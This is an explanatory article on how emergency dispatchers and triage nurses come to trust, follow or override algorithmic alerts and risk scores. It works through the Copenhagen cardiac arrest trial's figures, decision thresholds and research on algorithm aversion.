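# Trust in algorithmic decision support among emergency operators

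## What decision-support tools do in emergencies, and what it means to trust one

A decision-support tool is software that gives a person an alert, score or recommendation but leaves the decision to them. Ambulance dispatchers, police officers, control-room staff and triage nurses, who rank arriving patients by urgency, increasingly work with these tools. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call the person making the decision the "operator". Since the 1970s they have studied what makes operators trust automated equipment and whether that trust matches what the equipment can do. An operator who ignores a good tool loses its benefit, but following a tool in every case, even when there are signs that it is wrong, is called blanket reliance and repeats all the tool's errors.

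Suppose a dispatcher at the Copenhagen emergency medical services takes a call about a man who has collapsed in his kitchen. As the caller talks, software analyses the speech and updates every second the probability that the man is in cardiac arrest, meaning his heart has stopped pumping blood. About 80 seconds in, the probability passes a preset threshold and a prominent warning appears on the dispatcher's main screen. She is free to ignore it, but if she heeds it, her instructions are to send an ambulance and a physician-staffed vehicle immediately, and she must also coach the caller through chest compressions. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues tested this software in a randomised trial (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, 2021). The warning came on average 1.39 minutes into the call, and the dispatchers who saw it recognised the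 arrest at 1.72 minutes, about 20 seconds later, which is perhaps enough time to ask the caller one or two more questions.

### Alerts, scores and recommended actions

An alert is either on or off. The tool shows the same warning whether the probability is just above the threshold or close to certainty, and it shows nothing when the probability is just below the threshold.

A risk score keeps more of the information. Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, tested one at two Swedish dispatch centres for use when waiting low-priority patients outnumber available ambulances. The dispatcher selects the waiting patients, and the software estimates each patient's probability of four outcomes, including abnormal findings when the crew arrives and transport to hospital under lights and sirens. It combines these probabilities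 into one weighted score, then marks the patient with the highest score in red if the model's confidence is high or orange if it is low. The dispatcher confers with the nurses who took the calls and may send the ambulance to someone else.

A recommended action comes closer to the decision itself. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* describes a tool for emergency departments in the United States that predicts a patient's risk of needing critical care, emergency surgery or admission. It converts those risks into an acuity level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. The nurse sees the level within seconds, with reasons in ordinary language, and may assign a different one. A probability alone leaves open how much risk is enough for level 2, but here whoever set the thresholds decided that before the nurse met the patient.

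Little is known about how well such tools work in daily use, at least in dispatch. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026 and found eighteen. Eleven developed a model on past data, but none of these tested it on independent data or checked whether its predicted probabilities matched observed frequencies. Only two were randomised trials, and they showed no consistent improvement across dispatch outcomes. A dispatcher may therefore have no measured figure for how reliable her own tool is, which limits how well she can match her trust to its reliability.

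### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). They define trust as an attitude, the operator's expectation that the tool will help her reach her goals when she is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, what she does with the tool's output. Trustworthiness is the tool's actual capability, regardless of what anyone thinks of it.

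Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, using a model from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a dispatcher believes from past shifts that a tool's warnings are usually right, so she feels confident in them, intends to act on the next one, and sends the ambulance when it appears. Often, though, the intention does not lead to action. An operator may trust a tool but have no time to use it, or find that using it takes more effort than it saves. Her workload and confidence in her own skill also affect what she does. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that people also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust much.

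Some experimental evidence supports distinguishing trust as an attitude from reliance as a behaviour. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) reviews six studies of AI advice under risk. In the only experiment among them that deliberately introduced AI errors, people's reliance fell less than their stated trust. One experiment is weak evidence for a general rule, but it is reason to doubt that a trust questionnaire will predict what operators do.

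The Swedish trial shows how researchers can measure reliance without asking about trust. Dispatchers who saw the mark sent the first ambulance to the top-scored patient in 80.9% of cases, compared with 54.0% in the control group, where the software calculated the scores but hid them. The display therefore accounts for roughly 27 percentage points. These figures cannot establish whether the dispatchers trusted the score or simply found it convenient.

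Calibration is one of three properties Lee and See use to describe the fit between trust and trustworthiness. It is the match between how much the operator trusts the tool and how capable the tool is. Trust above the tool's capability is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust.

Resolution is how precisely an operator's trust reflects differences in a tool's capability. If a tool is excellent on some cases and mediocre on others, but the operator trusts it about equally on all of them, her trust has poor resolution. The Swedish trial seems to offer an example. The patient with the red, high-confidence mark was the sickest in 78.5% of cases, compared with 67.4% for orange (on a standard score of vital signs, counting ties as correct). Yet dispatchers followed red and orange marks almost equally often, 81.7% and 80.3% of the time. These last figures measure reliance rather than trust, and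 dispatchers may have had their own reasons in each case, but the colour apparently made little difference to whether they followed a mark.

The specificity of trust is how closely it is tied to a particular part of the tool or a particular moment. An operator with high functional specificity trusts some of the tool's functions more than others. For example, she might rely on its cardiac arrest warnings and discount its stroke warnings. If her trust has high temporal specificity, it changes with the tool's performance from one hour to the next. This was difficult in the Copenhagen trial, where the software processed only about three quarters of the calls because of downtime. The trial also hid half the warnings for comparison, so a blank screen could mean that the model had found nothing, that it was not running, or that its warning had been hidden. Dispatchers could not tell whether the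 software was running unless a warning appeared, so they could not adjust their trust when it stopped.

### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 the human-factors researchers Parasuraman and Riley named the ways reliance on automation goes wrong. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting a tool that could have helped. They added abuse, in which designers and managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on the people who work with it, leaving operators with whatever tasks are not automated.

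Lee and See's examples come from outside the emergency services. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers offered. In a dispatch centre, a dispatcher might misuse a tool by no longer asking whether the patient is breathing because no warning has appeared. This would be automation bias, the tendency to accept a tool's output instead of checking other available evidence. An example of disuse might be a dispatcher who ignores the tool's warnings after a month of false ones.

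In Lee and See's model, overtrust may lead to misuse, and distrust to disuse. These links are loose because how much people rely on a tool does not always match how much they trust it. A dispatcher who follows every warning because she fears a reprimand is misusing the tool, but she may not trust it at all, in which case training her to trust it less would not change her behavior.

### Accuracy when the emergency is rare

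Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse. They also found that false alarms are often frequent because designers weighed them against missed events without considering how rare the event is.

Sensitivity is the share of real emergencies that set off an alert. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that do not set one off, and is unrelated to Lee and See's specificity of trust. The base rate is the share of all cases that are emergencies. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct, which is the figure an operator needs when a warning is on her screen.

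The table applies them to the Copenhagen software. Its counts are calculated from the rounded percentages that Blomberg and colleagues published, so the number of false alerts may be off by about 80.

| | Cardiac arrest | No cardiac arrest | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 944 | 4,366 | 5,310 |
| No alert | 166 | 163,573 | 163,739 |
| All calls | 1,110 | 167,939 | 169,049 |

Sensitivity is 944 out of 1,110, or 85.0%. Specificity is 163,573 out of 167,939, or 97.4%. Both sound good, and the sensitivity was higher than the dispatchers' own 77.5%. But the positive predictive value is 944 out of 5,310, or 17.8%, so more than four warnings in five were false. Only 2.6% of the ordinary calls set off a false alert, but there were about 150 ordinary calls for every arrest. In general:

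$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{base rate} + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \text{base rate})}$$

If the base rate were 10%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, 78% of alerts would be correct. At the real base rate of 0.7%, the designers would have to cut false alerts from 2.6% to about 0.6% of ordinary calls for half the alerts to be correct.

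Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) described warning systems as usually having a low positive predictive value, meaning that only a small share of their alarms are correct. The danger is so rare that this is often true even of a very sensitive detector with a very strict threshold. Operators therefore often respond slowly or not at all. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* makes the same point about cars.

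Calibrated trust in the Copenhagen tool would be uncomfortable, because dispatchers would have to take its warnings seriously while knowing that most are wrong. A warning raises the probability that a call concerns a cardiac arrest about 27-fold, from about 1 in 150 to more than 1 in 6. These figures are averages over all calls, so they leave out what a dispatcher may know about a particular call, such as that the patient can be heard talking in the background.

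### What sets emergency decisions apart

Accountants and radiologists also work with imperfect software, but they usually have time to check again. According to *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, a triage nurse has 3 to 5 minutes to put together a patient's complaint, vital signs and history. The dispatcher in Copenhagen has seconds. This lack of time probably has a direct effect on how much people rely on a tool. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people relied more on an AI's suggestions when they had little time to look at the case beforehand, and followed them less blindly when they had enough time to evaluate them afterwards.

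Rarity also slows learning. The 1,110 arrests in the table occurred over 16 months, a little over two a day, compared with about eleven warnings a day. Dispatchers across all shifts shared these warnings, so each dispatcher gained experience with true warnings slowly and with false ones about four to five times as fast.

The two possible errors do unequal harm. Missing a cardiac arrest can lead to a death, while sending an unnecessary ambulance takes up a crew's time. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that following every warning would have led to 54 more recognised arrests and 1,519 more ambulances sent with lights and sirens, or about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised. Many people would accept that ratio, at least when ambulances are available. The Swedish centres often had none to spare, and the median wait in the trial was 45 minutes, so sending a crew to one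 patient left another without it. When a police officer acts on a false alert, the person harmed may have done nothing wrong.

Operators often never learn how a case ended. A dispatcher's part is usually over once the crew arrives, and the diagnosis comes later, from people she may never meet. The Copenhagen researchers identified correct warnings by linking calls to the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry, and the Swedish trial assessed patients mostly by the vital signs that ambulance crews recorded on arrival. Neither trial measured how often dispatchers hear what happened to a patient, so the extent of the problem is unknown. Dispatchers who don't hear can't use experience to correct how much they trust the tool. The feedback dispatchers do get is probably skewed, because a death after an ignored warning may lead to a complaint, but no one reports back when a dispatcher was right to ignore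 one.

### When operator and tool disagree

The tools in Copenhagen, Sweden and the United States all let the operator override the output, by departing from it or ignoring it, but they don't determine what happens to her afterwards. In the Copenhagen trial, a central database stored the exact time of every warning, heeded or ignored, and the service recorded every call. An investigator with access to such records could see to the second when a warning appeared and that the dispatcher did not act on it, but the record of that one call would not include the thousands of false warnings that made her doubt it.

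Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 American emergency medical clinicians, whose worries about AI included legal issues, the loss of professional autonomy and technical reliability. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* also lists accountability as an open concern when an AI recommendation leads to harm. Following the tool does not necessarily protect operators from blame, because the decision to follow it was also formally theirs.

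An employer can settle part of this beforehand by giving operators the authority to decide and promising to defend a reasonable decision even if the outcome is bad. This is called organisational backing. Without it, the dispatcher with the warning on her screen has 20 seconds to weigh both whether the man in the kitchen is in cardiac arrest and what will happen to her if she is wrong. If she ignores the warning for reasons that were sound at the time and he dies, she may have to answer for that decision alone, or the service that gave her the tool may share responsibility.

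## When an operator should follow an alert and when to override it

Most cardiac arrest warnings that Copenhagen dispatchers receive from their software are false, yet the software detects more arrests than the dispatchers do. Whether a dispatcher should act on a warning depends on how likely an arrest is and how much worse it would be to miss one than to send a crew unnecessarily. She may also have noticed something the software's estimate leaves out. The Copenhagen trial recorded how dispatchers handled these warnings, and its counts are detailed enough to work through the decision in numbers.

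### The Copenhagen trial

Blomberg and colleagues ran the trial from September 2018 to December 2019 in an emergency service for 1.8 million people. Of the dispatchers, 70% were nurses and the rest were paramedics. All had six weeks of training in communication, setting priorities and coaching callers through chest compressions. Whenever the software's estimate passed the threshold in an eligible call, a random number generator determined whether the warning appeared on the dispatcher's screen. The software displayed the warning in 2,581 of these 5,242 calls and hid it in the other 2,661.

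The researchers then checked the calls against the national cardiac arrest registry and set aside 4,283 false alarms. They also excluded 305 other calls, such as repeat calls about the same incident and calls in which someone had already started chest compressions. This left 654 confirmed arrests, 318 with the warning shown and 336 with it hidden.

Dispatchers recognised 296 of the 318 arrests (93.1%) when they could see the warning and 304 of the 336 (90.5%) when they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant (P = .15). On average, they recognised the arrest 20 seconds after a visible warning and 22 seconds after a hidden one would have appeared. They began coaching callers through compressions in 64.8% of the calls with a visible warning and 61.9% of the others.

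The trial could have missed a modest benefit. A rough calculation from the counts puts the effect of the warnings on recognition between 2 percentage points worse and 7 points better. Blomberg and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, the margin by which the software had outperformed dispatchers in an earlier study. But the trial analysed only cardiac arrests that the software had flagged, and dispatchers recognised 90.5% of those without a warning, so even perfect recognition would have been an improvement of only 9.5 points.

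Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, also suggest that Copenhagen's dispatchers were already too good to improve much, or had lost confidence in the software after repeated false alarms. Two of the paper's authors work for Corti, a Danish company that makes such software. Blomberg and colleagues also say that the dispatchers had too little training in using the software, and that they may have learned from the warnings they saw and so done better in calls where the warning was hidden.

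### Studies since the trial

The software in the trial dates from 2018, and researchers have since learned more about the accuracy of such tools than about their effect on dispatchers. Lee and colleagues found no second randomised trial of cardiac arrest warnings, but they did find two evaluations of software already in use. In one, the software recognised 86% of arrests, at a median of 72 seconds into the call compared with 94 seconds for dispatchers. In the other, sensitivity was 84.5% and positive predictive value was 17.1%, close to the trial's figures. Lee and colleagues rated both evaluations at high risk of bias. They also found two studies of large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, but these used scenarios and simulated calls instead of real emergencies.

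The next substantial test may come from Canada. Heart & Stroke's *Leading Canadian researchers awarded $5M to advance cardiac arrest prediction* (2026) announced the funding in June, and The Ottawa Hospital's *Can AI help 9-1-1 telecommunicators save lives by detecting more cardiac arrests?* describes the plan. Call-takers at several 9-1-1 centres will work with the software in some periods and without it in others. Unlike the Copenhagen display, the Canadian one will show how likely an arrest is and why. The researchers will study whether call-takers trust and use the software, how often bystanders start chest compressions, and how many patients survive.

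Christian Vaillancourt, who leads the study, says early testing suggests that survival could improve by about five per cent. The Copenhagen software also did well on past calls, but the trial then found no clear effect on dispatchers, so his estimate remains unproven until the study's results are in.

### The decision threshold

Let p be the probability that the patient is in cardiac arrest, given everything the dispatcher has to go on. If she follows the warning, she is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the mistake costs C, which is mainly a crew's time and perhaps a longer wait for someone else. If she ignores the warning, she is wrong with probability p, and the mistake costs M, which is mainly the patient's lost chance of survival. The Ottawa Hospital puts that loss at about 10% for every minute without chest compressions. On average, following the warning costs less than ignoring it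 when

$$(1-p)\,C < p\,M$$

which rearranges to

$$p > \frac{C}{C+M}$$

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability of an emergency above which acting has better results, on average, than not acting. In 1975, the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived a threshold of this kind for doctors who must decide whether to treat a patient before they are certain of the diagnosis.

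C also includes any harm from compressing the chest of someone whose heart is beating. *How likely is the patient to be in cardiac arrest?* (Perera, Riou and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that this harm is low compared with the benefit to patients in arrest.

To use the formula, a service has to decide how bad a missed arrest is compared with a false response. Following every warning in Copenhagen would have meant about 28 extra responses for each additional arrest recognised. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a service considers this exchange just barely worthwhile, so that M is 28 times C. The threshold is then

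$$\frac{C}{C+28C} = \frac{1}{29} \approx 3.4\%$$

The software's positive predictive value is 17.8%, five times this threshold, so a dispatcher with no other information should follow the warning even though it is probably false. Following 100 warnings would produce about 82 false responses, while ignoring them all would do as much harm as about 500 false responses.

This calculation includes only harm to patients and the service. An operator who fears blame may also consider the harm to herself and arrive at a different threshold.

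### Adding what the operator knows

A dispatcher can also learn more from the caller before deciding whether to follow a warning. In the Copenhagen protocol described in *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022), a dispatcher who sees a warning asks the caller again whether the patient is conscious and breathing.

Suppose the caller puts a hand on the patient's chest and counts out slow, regular breaths. Suppose also that callers give an account like this ten times as often when there is no arrest as when there is one. The factor of ten is illustrative, not a measured value. The easiest way to combine it with the warning is to use odds, which are the probability of an arrest divided by the probability of no arrest. The dispatcher divides the odds by ten:

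$$\frac{0.178}{0.822} \times \frac{1}{10} \approx 0.0217$$

Odds of 0.0217 are a probability of about 2.1%, below the 3.4% threshold, so she is right to override the warning. In 100 such calls, she would avoid about 98 false responses and miss about two arrests. The missed arrests would do as much harm as 59 false responses. In those two calls her decision would look wrong afterwards, although it was the better one on the evidence she had.

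Whether a dispatcher should follow an alert depends on how many false responses are as bad as one missed arrest. The table shows what the dispatcher should do if that number is 4, 28 or 100.

| False responses as bad as one miss | Decision threshold | After the warning alone (17.8%) | After the warning and the caller's account (2.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | Override | Override |
| 28 | 3.4% | Follow | Override |
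| 100 | 1.0% | Follow | Follow |

A service with no spare ambulances has a higher C, which moves it up the table. At a ratio of 28, the dispatcher should override the alert only if she has evidence that is at least six times as common in calls without a cardiac arrest as in calls with one.

Real evidence is often weaker than this. Perera and colleagues studied 375 calls in Western Australia that call-takers had dispatched as cardiac arrests, 320 of them correctly. The caller said at some point that the patient was breathing in 22 of the 320 true arrests and 10 of the 55 other calls, so this was only about 2.6 times as common without an arrest. Evidence of that strength would lower the probability of arrest after a Copenhagen warning from 17.8% to about 7.6%, and the dispatcher should still send the full response.

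A caller's "yes" when asked if the patient is breathing is weak evidence, partly because many patients gasp for some minutes after their heart stops. Callers easily mistake this gasping, called agonal breathing, for normal breathing. According to the Ottawa Hospital, about a quarter of people in cardiac arrest make such sounds, which account for up to half of all missed cases. The Australian study probably understates how reliable a "yes" is in general, because it left out calls in which the caller's account had persuaded the call-taker that there was no arrest.

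The Copenhagen counts give a rough idea of how much dispatchers' overall judgment adds to a warning. After the exclusions, 654 of 4,937 warnings (13.2%) were correct. Dispatchers failed to recognise 54 of these arrests and gave less than a full response to 1,519 of the false alarms. Following the warning would have changed the decision in these 1,573 calls, but only 3.4% of the patients were in arrest. Dispatchers were therefore fairly good at telling which flagged calls were less serious. They were about four times as likely to decide against treating a call as an arrest when there was no arrest as when there was one, which is useful evidence but well short of the factor of ten in the example.

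That 3.4% equals the threshold because the ratio of 28 comes from the same two counts. At that ratio, following every warning would have worked exactly as well as the dispatchers' own judgment. It would have worked better if missing an arrest is worse than 28 false responses, and less well if it is not as bad. A dispatcher who overrode warnings only on strong evidence might do better than either approach.

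### When the tool and the operator use the same words

Dividing the odds by ten is correct only if the software has not already used the dispatcher's evidence. Amann and colleagues explain that the software analyses both the dispatcher's questions and the caller's answers. Suppose the caller said early on that the patient was breathing, and the software's estimate passed the threshold anyway. The estimate already partly reflects that answer, so a dispatcher who lowers the probability because of it is counting the same evidence twice. If the estimate fully reflects the answer, she should not change the probability.

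A dispatcher weighing evidence against a cardiac arrest warning needs to know how much more common that evidence is in flagged calls without an arrest than in flagged calls with one. Her experience comes mostly from calls that were not flagged. A report of normal breathing may be excellent evidence across all calls, because most patients who seem to be breathing are. It is likely to be weaker evidence in flagged calls, because these include many of the arrests in which the caller has mistaken gasping for normal breathing.

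Dispatchers and software also tend to make the same mistakes. In one evaluation that Lee and colleagues reviewed, the arrests the software missed often involved misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports of normal breathing or language barriers. *Barriers to recognition of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest during emergency medical calls* (Alfsen, Møller and colleagues, 2015) lists callers' descriptions of signs of life and patients' agonal breathing among the influences on dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrest that earlier studies had identified.

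This overlap appears to be large in the trial. Without a visible warning, dispatchers recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the software flagged, and the software flagged 85.0% of all arrests. Multiplying these rates gives 76.9% of all arrests both flagged by the software and recognised by dispatchers, almost all of the 77.5% that dispatchers recognised overall. By this estimate, dispatchers recognised hardly any of the arrests that the software missed. The estimate is rough because the trial excluded some flagged calls, but it is a reason not to treat the software as an independent second opinion. If a confused account leaves the dispatcher unsure and no warning appears, the same confusion may explain both.

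New evidence has to be something the software did not have when it issued the warning. A second caller at the same address might describe the patient differently, or the dispatcher might realise that the software has mistranscribed a caller with a strong accent. An answer the caller gives after the warning is also new, though a caller who mistook gasping for breathing the first time will probably do so again. The Copenhagen display showed no reasons for its warnings, so dispatchers could not check which of the caller's words had contributed to them.

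### Meehl's broken leg

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of a good reason to override a formula. A formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but then someone learns that he has just broken his leg. No sensible person would still rely on the 90% figure. The formula does not include broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data behind it, but the injury is easy to verify and will almost certainly keep him from going.

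Software may flag a call as a possible cardiac arrest because the caller says her husband collapsed and stopped breathing, when she is describing what happened last year and is calling today about his sprained ankle. Or the patient himself may take the phone and ask what is going on. In either case the dispatcher knows a fact that rules out a cardiac arrest at that moment, so she should override the alert and doesn't need to estimate a probability first.

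When a caller sounds too calm for a cardiac arrest, the dispatcher has to guess how much that evidence is worth, which is not the case with a broken leg. Alfsen and colleagues also list callers' emotional state among the influences on whether dispatchers recognise an arrest, and it may mislead them. Many people stay calm in an emergency, so calmness is not decisive.

Meehl thought that "broken legs", unusual facts that justify overriding a formula, were uncommon, and later research suggests that experts believe they have found one too often. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). They concluded that when clinicians were free to override a formula, they introduced more errors than they corrected. In one study they discussed, a formula correctly identified 83% of cases of progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence test results.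 Clinicians who saw the formula's answer before giving their own identified only 68% if they were inexperienced and 75% if they were experienced.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and the rest did better. Neither clinicians nor judges work under a dispatcher's time pressure, and in the Copenhagen figures dispatchers separated likely from unlikely cardiac arrests reasonably well. Still, these studies give reason to doubt that experienced people's overrides are usually sound, though the best judges' results are a reason not to forbid overrides altogether.

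### When an operator can trust her intuition

Operators often override alerts on intuition. An experienced dispatcher may sense that a call is not a cardiac arrest before she can say why. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust such judgments. Kahneman studied errors of judgment, while Klein studied experts such as fire commanders, who often make good decisions without consciously comparing options. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they found that they agreed on more than they had expected.

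Kahneman and Klein concluded that expert intuition deserves trust only under two conditions. The cues an expert can perceive must have a stable connection to what happens next, and the expert must have had enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn that connection. Experienced firefighters and nurses often meet both conditions, while people who pick stocks or forecast distant political events generally don't. They also warned against judging an intuition by how confident the expert feels, since people can feel just as sure when they have had no chance to learn whether such intuitions are right.

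Emergency calls contain useful cues. In the Australian study, 98% of the patients whom callers described as dead were in arrest, compared with 64% of those described as gasping, a group of only eleven. But callers' wording varies so much that Perera and colleagues needed 23 categories to cover it.

Dispatchers also get little practice with cardiac arrests. The Australian centre had 85 call-takers, so the 320 confirmed arrests in the study average fewer than four per call-taker over six months. The true number is higher but still small, since the study left out missed arrests and those with an evident cause such as choking or hanging. Dispatchers who seldom hear how their cases ended also get little feedback.

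The same dispatcher may have excellent intuition about other parts of the call. She talks to callers all day, and if she suspects one has misunderstood a question, she can ask again and find out within seconds. Kahneman and Klein noted that professionals often have expertise in some of their tasks and not in others. By their criteria, her sense that the caller is confused about whose breathing she is asking about is probably a better reason to doubt a warning than her sense that the patient's heart is beating.

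Dispatchers cannot calculate odds during an emergency call, so the service has to work out a simple rule for them beforehand. Amann and colleagues think patients would probably do best if dispatchers followed the software in most cases and watched only for obvious errors. The trial's results are consistent with this if missing a cardiac arrest is much worse than sending an unnecessary ambulance. But the service had not presented the software to dispatchers this way. Amann and colleagues add that such a rule would take away much of the dispatchers' autonomy while leaving them responsible for the decision, and that some would be less willing than others to accept it.

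## How operators learn to trust or distrust a tool

Operators form an opinion of a decision-support tool before it gives them any warnings. They revise that opinion as they see the tool succeed or fail and hear about colleagues' cases, until following or ignoring the tool becomes a habit. Even careful operators can trust a tool too much or too little, because the outcomes they hear about are seldom a representative sample of its performance.

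### Expectations before use

Experienced ambulance staff often trust their own observations more than a device at first. In *Emergency medical services providers' perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence*, Leonardsen, Hardeland and colleagues (2025) had 24 ambulance workers in Norway and Sweden assess simulated stroke patients. They could use a helmet-shaped device that checks for stroke in about 45 seconds with microwaves and AI. All thought such a tool could be useful, especially for patients with vague symptoms such as dizziness, but most said they would give its result less weight than their other evidence. One said the largest cornerstone of the assessment was the "clinical glance", the feeling a worker gets almost immediately on seeing a patient.

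The Swedish workers were particularly wary of a negative result. If the device detected no stroke, most would still not feel confident taking the patient anywhere but a hospital. The Norwegians said they would have to choose to trust the tool, but there were only six of them, so the difference between the countries may mean little. Workers in both countries also complained that hospital doctors did not believe their reports of obvious symptoms. They expected the device to be useful only if the doctors trusted it too.

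Some operators want to know how a tool works before they trust it. One of the 18 Shanghai triage nurses in *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* said that nurses were not unwilling to trust AI, but did not know the logic behind its judgments.

Outside the emergency services, people are often readier to accept an algorithm's advice. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked participants to guess a person's weight from a photograph, gave them advice and let them revise their guess. Everyone received the same advice, but some were told that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. The researchers measured how far each participant moved towards it:

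$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}}{\text{advice} - \text{first guess}}$$

A participant who first guesses 70 kg, hears 80 kg and settles on 74 kg gives the advice a weight of 0.4. The average weight was about 0.45 for advice attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 for advice attributed to people. Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation. It weakened when participants had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. National security professionals, who make forecasts at work, also took less of the algorithm's advice than lay people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. An ambulance worker who relies on a clinical glance probably has more in common with these professionals than with someone guessing weights online.

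### First encounters

People may stop trusting an algorithm after seeing its first mistakes. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey tested this in five experiments, published as *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In most of them, participants used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. In the others, they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Participants first either watched a statistical model make practice forecasts and saw the true answers, made practice forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's, usually their own.

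People's forecasts had 15 to 29% more error than the model's for the students and 90 to 97% more for the airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it outperform them. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

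The two sets of results conflict less than their titles suggest. Logg's participants did not see how accurate the algorithm was, and Dietvorst's were more willing to use the model before they had seen it make mistakes. People may therefore favor an algorithm until they see it make errors. They also prefer an algorithm to a stranger's judgment more readily than to their own. An operator who sees a warning usually compares it with her own judgment, so Dietvorst's experiments match her situation more closely.

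People may lose less trust in a tool after it errs if they have some control over it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were considerably more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Operators who can override a tool have more control than those participants had, but they also see cruder errors, since a cardiac arrest warning can't be nearly right the way a forecast can.

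### Learning from outcomes

How much should an operator's opinion change when a warning turns out to be right or wrong? Suppose that before she sees any warnings, she expects a share *e* of them to be correct. Suppose also that she holds this expectation as firmly as if she had already seen *w* warnings. Once she has learned the outcomes of *n* warnings, of which *h* were correct, her estimate of the tool's positive predictive value is

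$$\frac{we + h}{w + n}$$

This is a standard form of Bayesian updating, the mathematical rule for revising a belief based on evidence. If she starts at 50% and is as sure of that estimate as if she had already seen ten warnings, one false warning lowers it to 5/11 (45.5%) and one correct warning raises it to 6/11 (54.5%). Each further outcome changes it a little less.

With a tool as accurate as the Copenhagen software, 17.8% of warnings are correct. The table shows how the operator's estimate depends on the share of outcomes she hears about, both after 100 warnings and in the limit of unlimited experience. The figures assume average numbers of correct and false warnings, so a real operator's estimate would vary around them.

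| What the operator learns | After 100 warnings | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Every outcome | 20.7% | 17.8% |
| One outcome in ten, at random | 33.9% | 17.8% |
| No outcomes | 50% | 50% |
| 90% of correct warnings, 10% of false ones | 61.4% | 66.1% |
| 10% of correct warnings, 90% of false ones | 7.9% | 2.3% |

Feedback that goes missing at random slows the operator down, but she still gets to the right answer. One-sided feedback takes her to a wrong answer, and more experience only makes her surer of it. If *r* is the true positive predictive value, and she hears about a share *c* of correct warnings and a share *f* of false ones, her estimate approaches

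$$\frac{rc}{rc + (1-r)f}$$

The bias in this feedback depends on how a service works. Dispatchers hear mostly about false warnings if crews radio back when they find a patient sitting up and talking, and mostly about correct ones if they hear only about complaints after a death. With the 3.4% decision threshold from the Copenhagen example, an operator who has come to believe that only 2.3% of warnings are correct, as in the bottom row of the table, will override warnings she should follow.

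An operator's own decisions can also cut off the feedback she learns from. Suppose 30% of a tool's warnings are correct, and following them is worthwhile if more than 20% are. A new operator expects 50% to be correct and gives that expectation the same weight as two observed warnings. If the first four warnings are false, her estimate falls to 1/6, or 16.7%, and she stops following them. If no one checks the patients whose warnings she ignores, she never finds out that her estimate is too low. The chance of four false warnings in a row is 0.7⁴, or 24%, so about a quarter of new operators would give up on a good tool after its first four warnings. Those whose early warnings are more often correct keep following them and eventually learn the true figure.

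The organisational researchers Jerker Denrell and James March called this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat which sits on a hot stove lid will never again sit even on a cold one. Dispatch is usually less extreme than the example, because an ambulance often still goes to the patient, but at a lower priority. The crew then knows what was wrong with the patient, and the dispatcher could learn it if someone passed it on.

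### False alarms and missed emergencies

Psychologists use the term "cry-wolf effect" for people's tendency to respond less to alarms after repeated false ones. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995) measured it by interrupting students during a task with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were genuine. About 90% of the students responded to alarms at roughly the rate at which the alarms were genuine.

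This habit, known as probability matching, would work badly for a dispatcher. If 17.8% of warnings are correct and she acts on 17.8% of them at random, she responds to about 3 of the 18 arrests in every 100 warnings and ignores the other 15. A real dispatcher does not pick at random, and if she has good evidence from the call, she can ignore many warnings and miss far fewer arrests. The share of alarms an operator ignores therefore does not show a cry-wolf effect unless she is also ignoring genuine ones.

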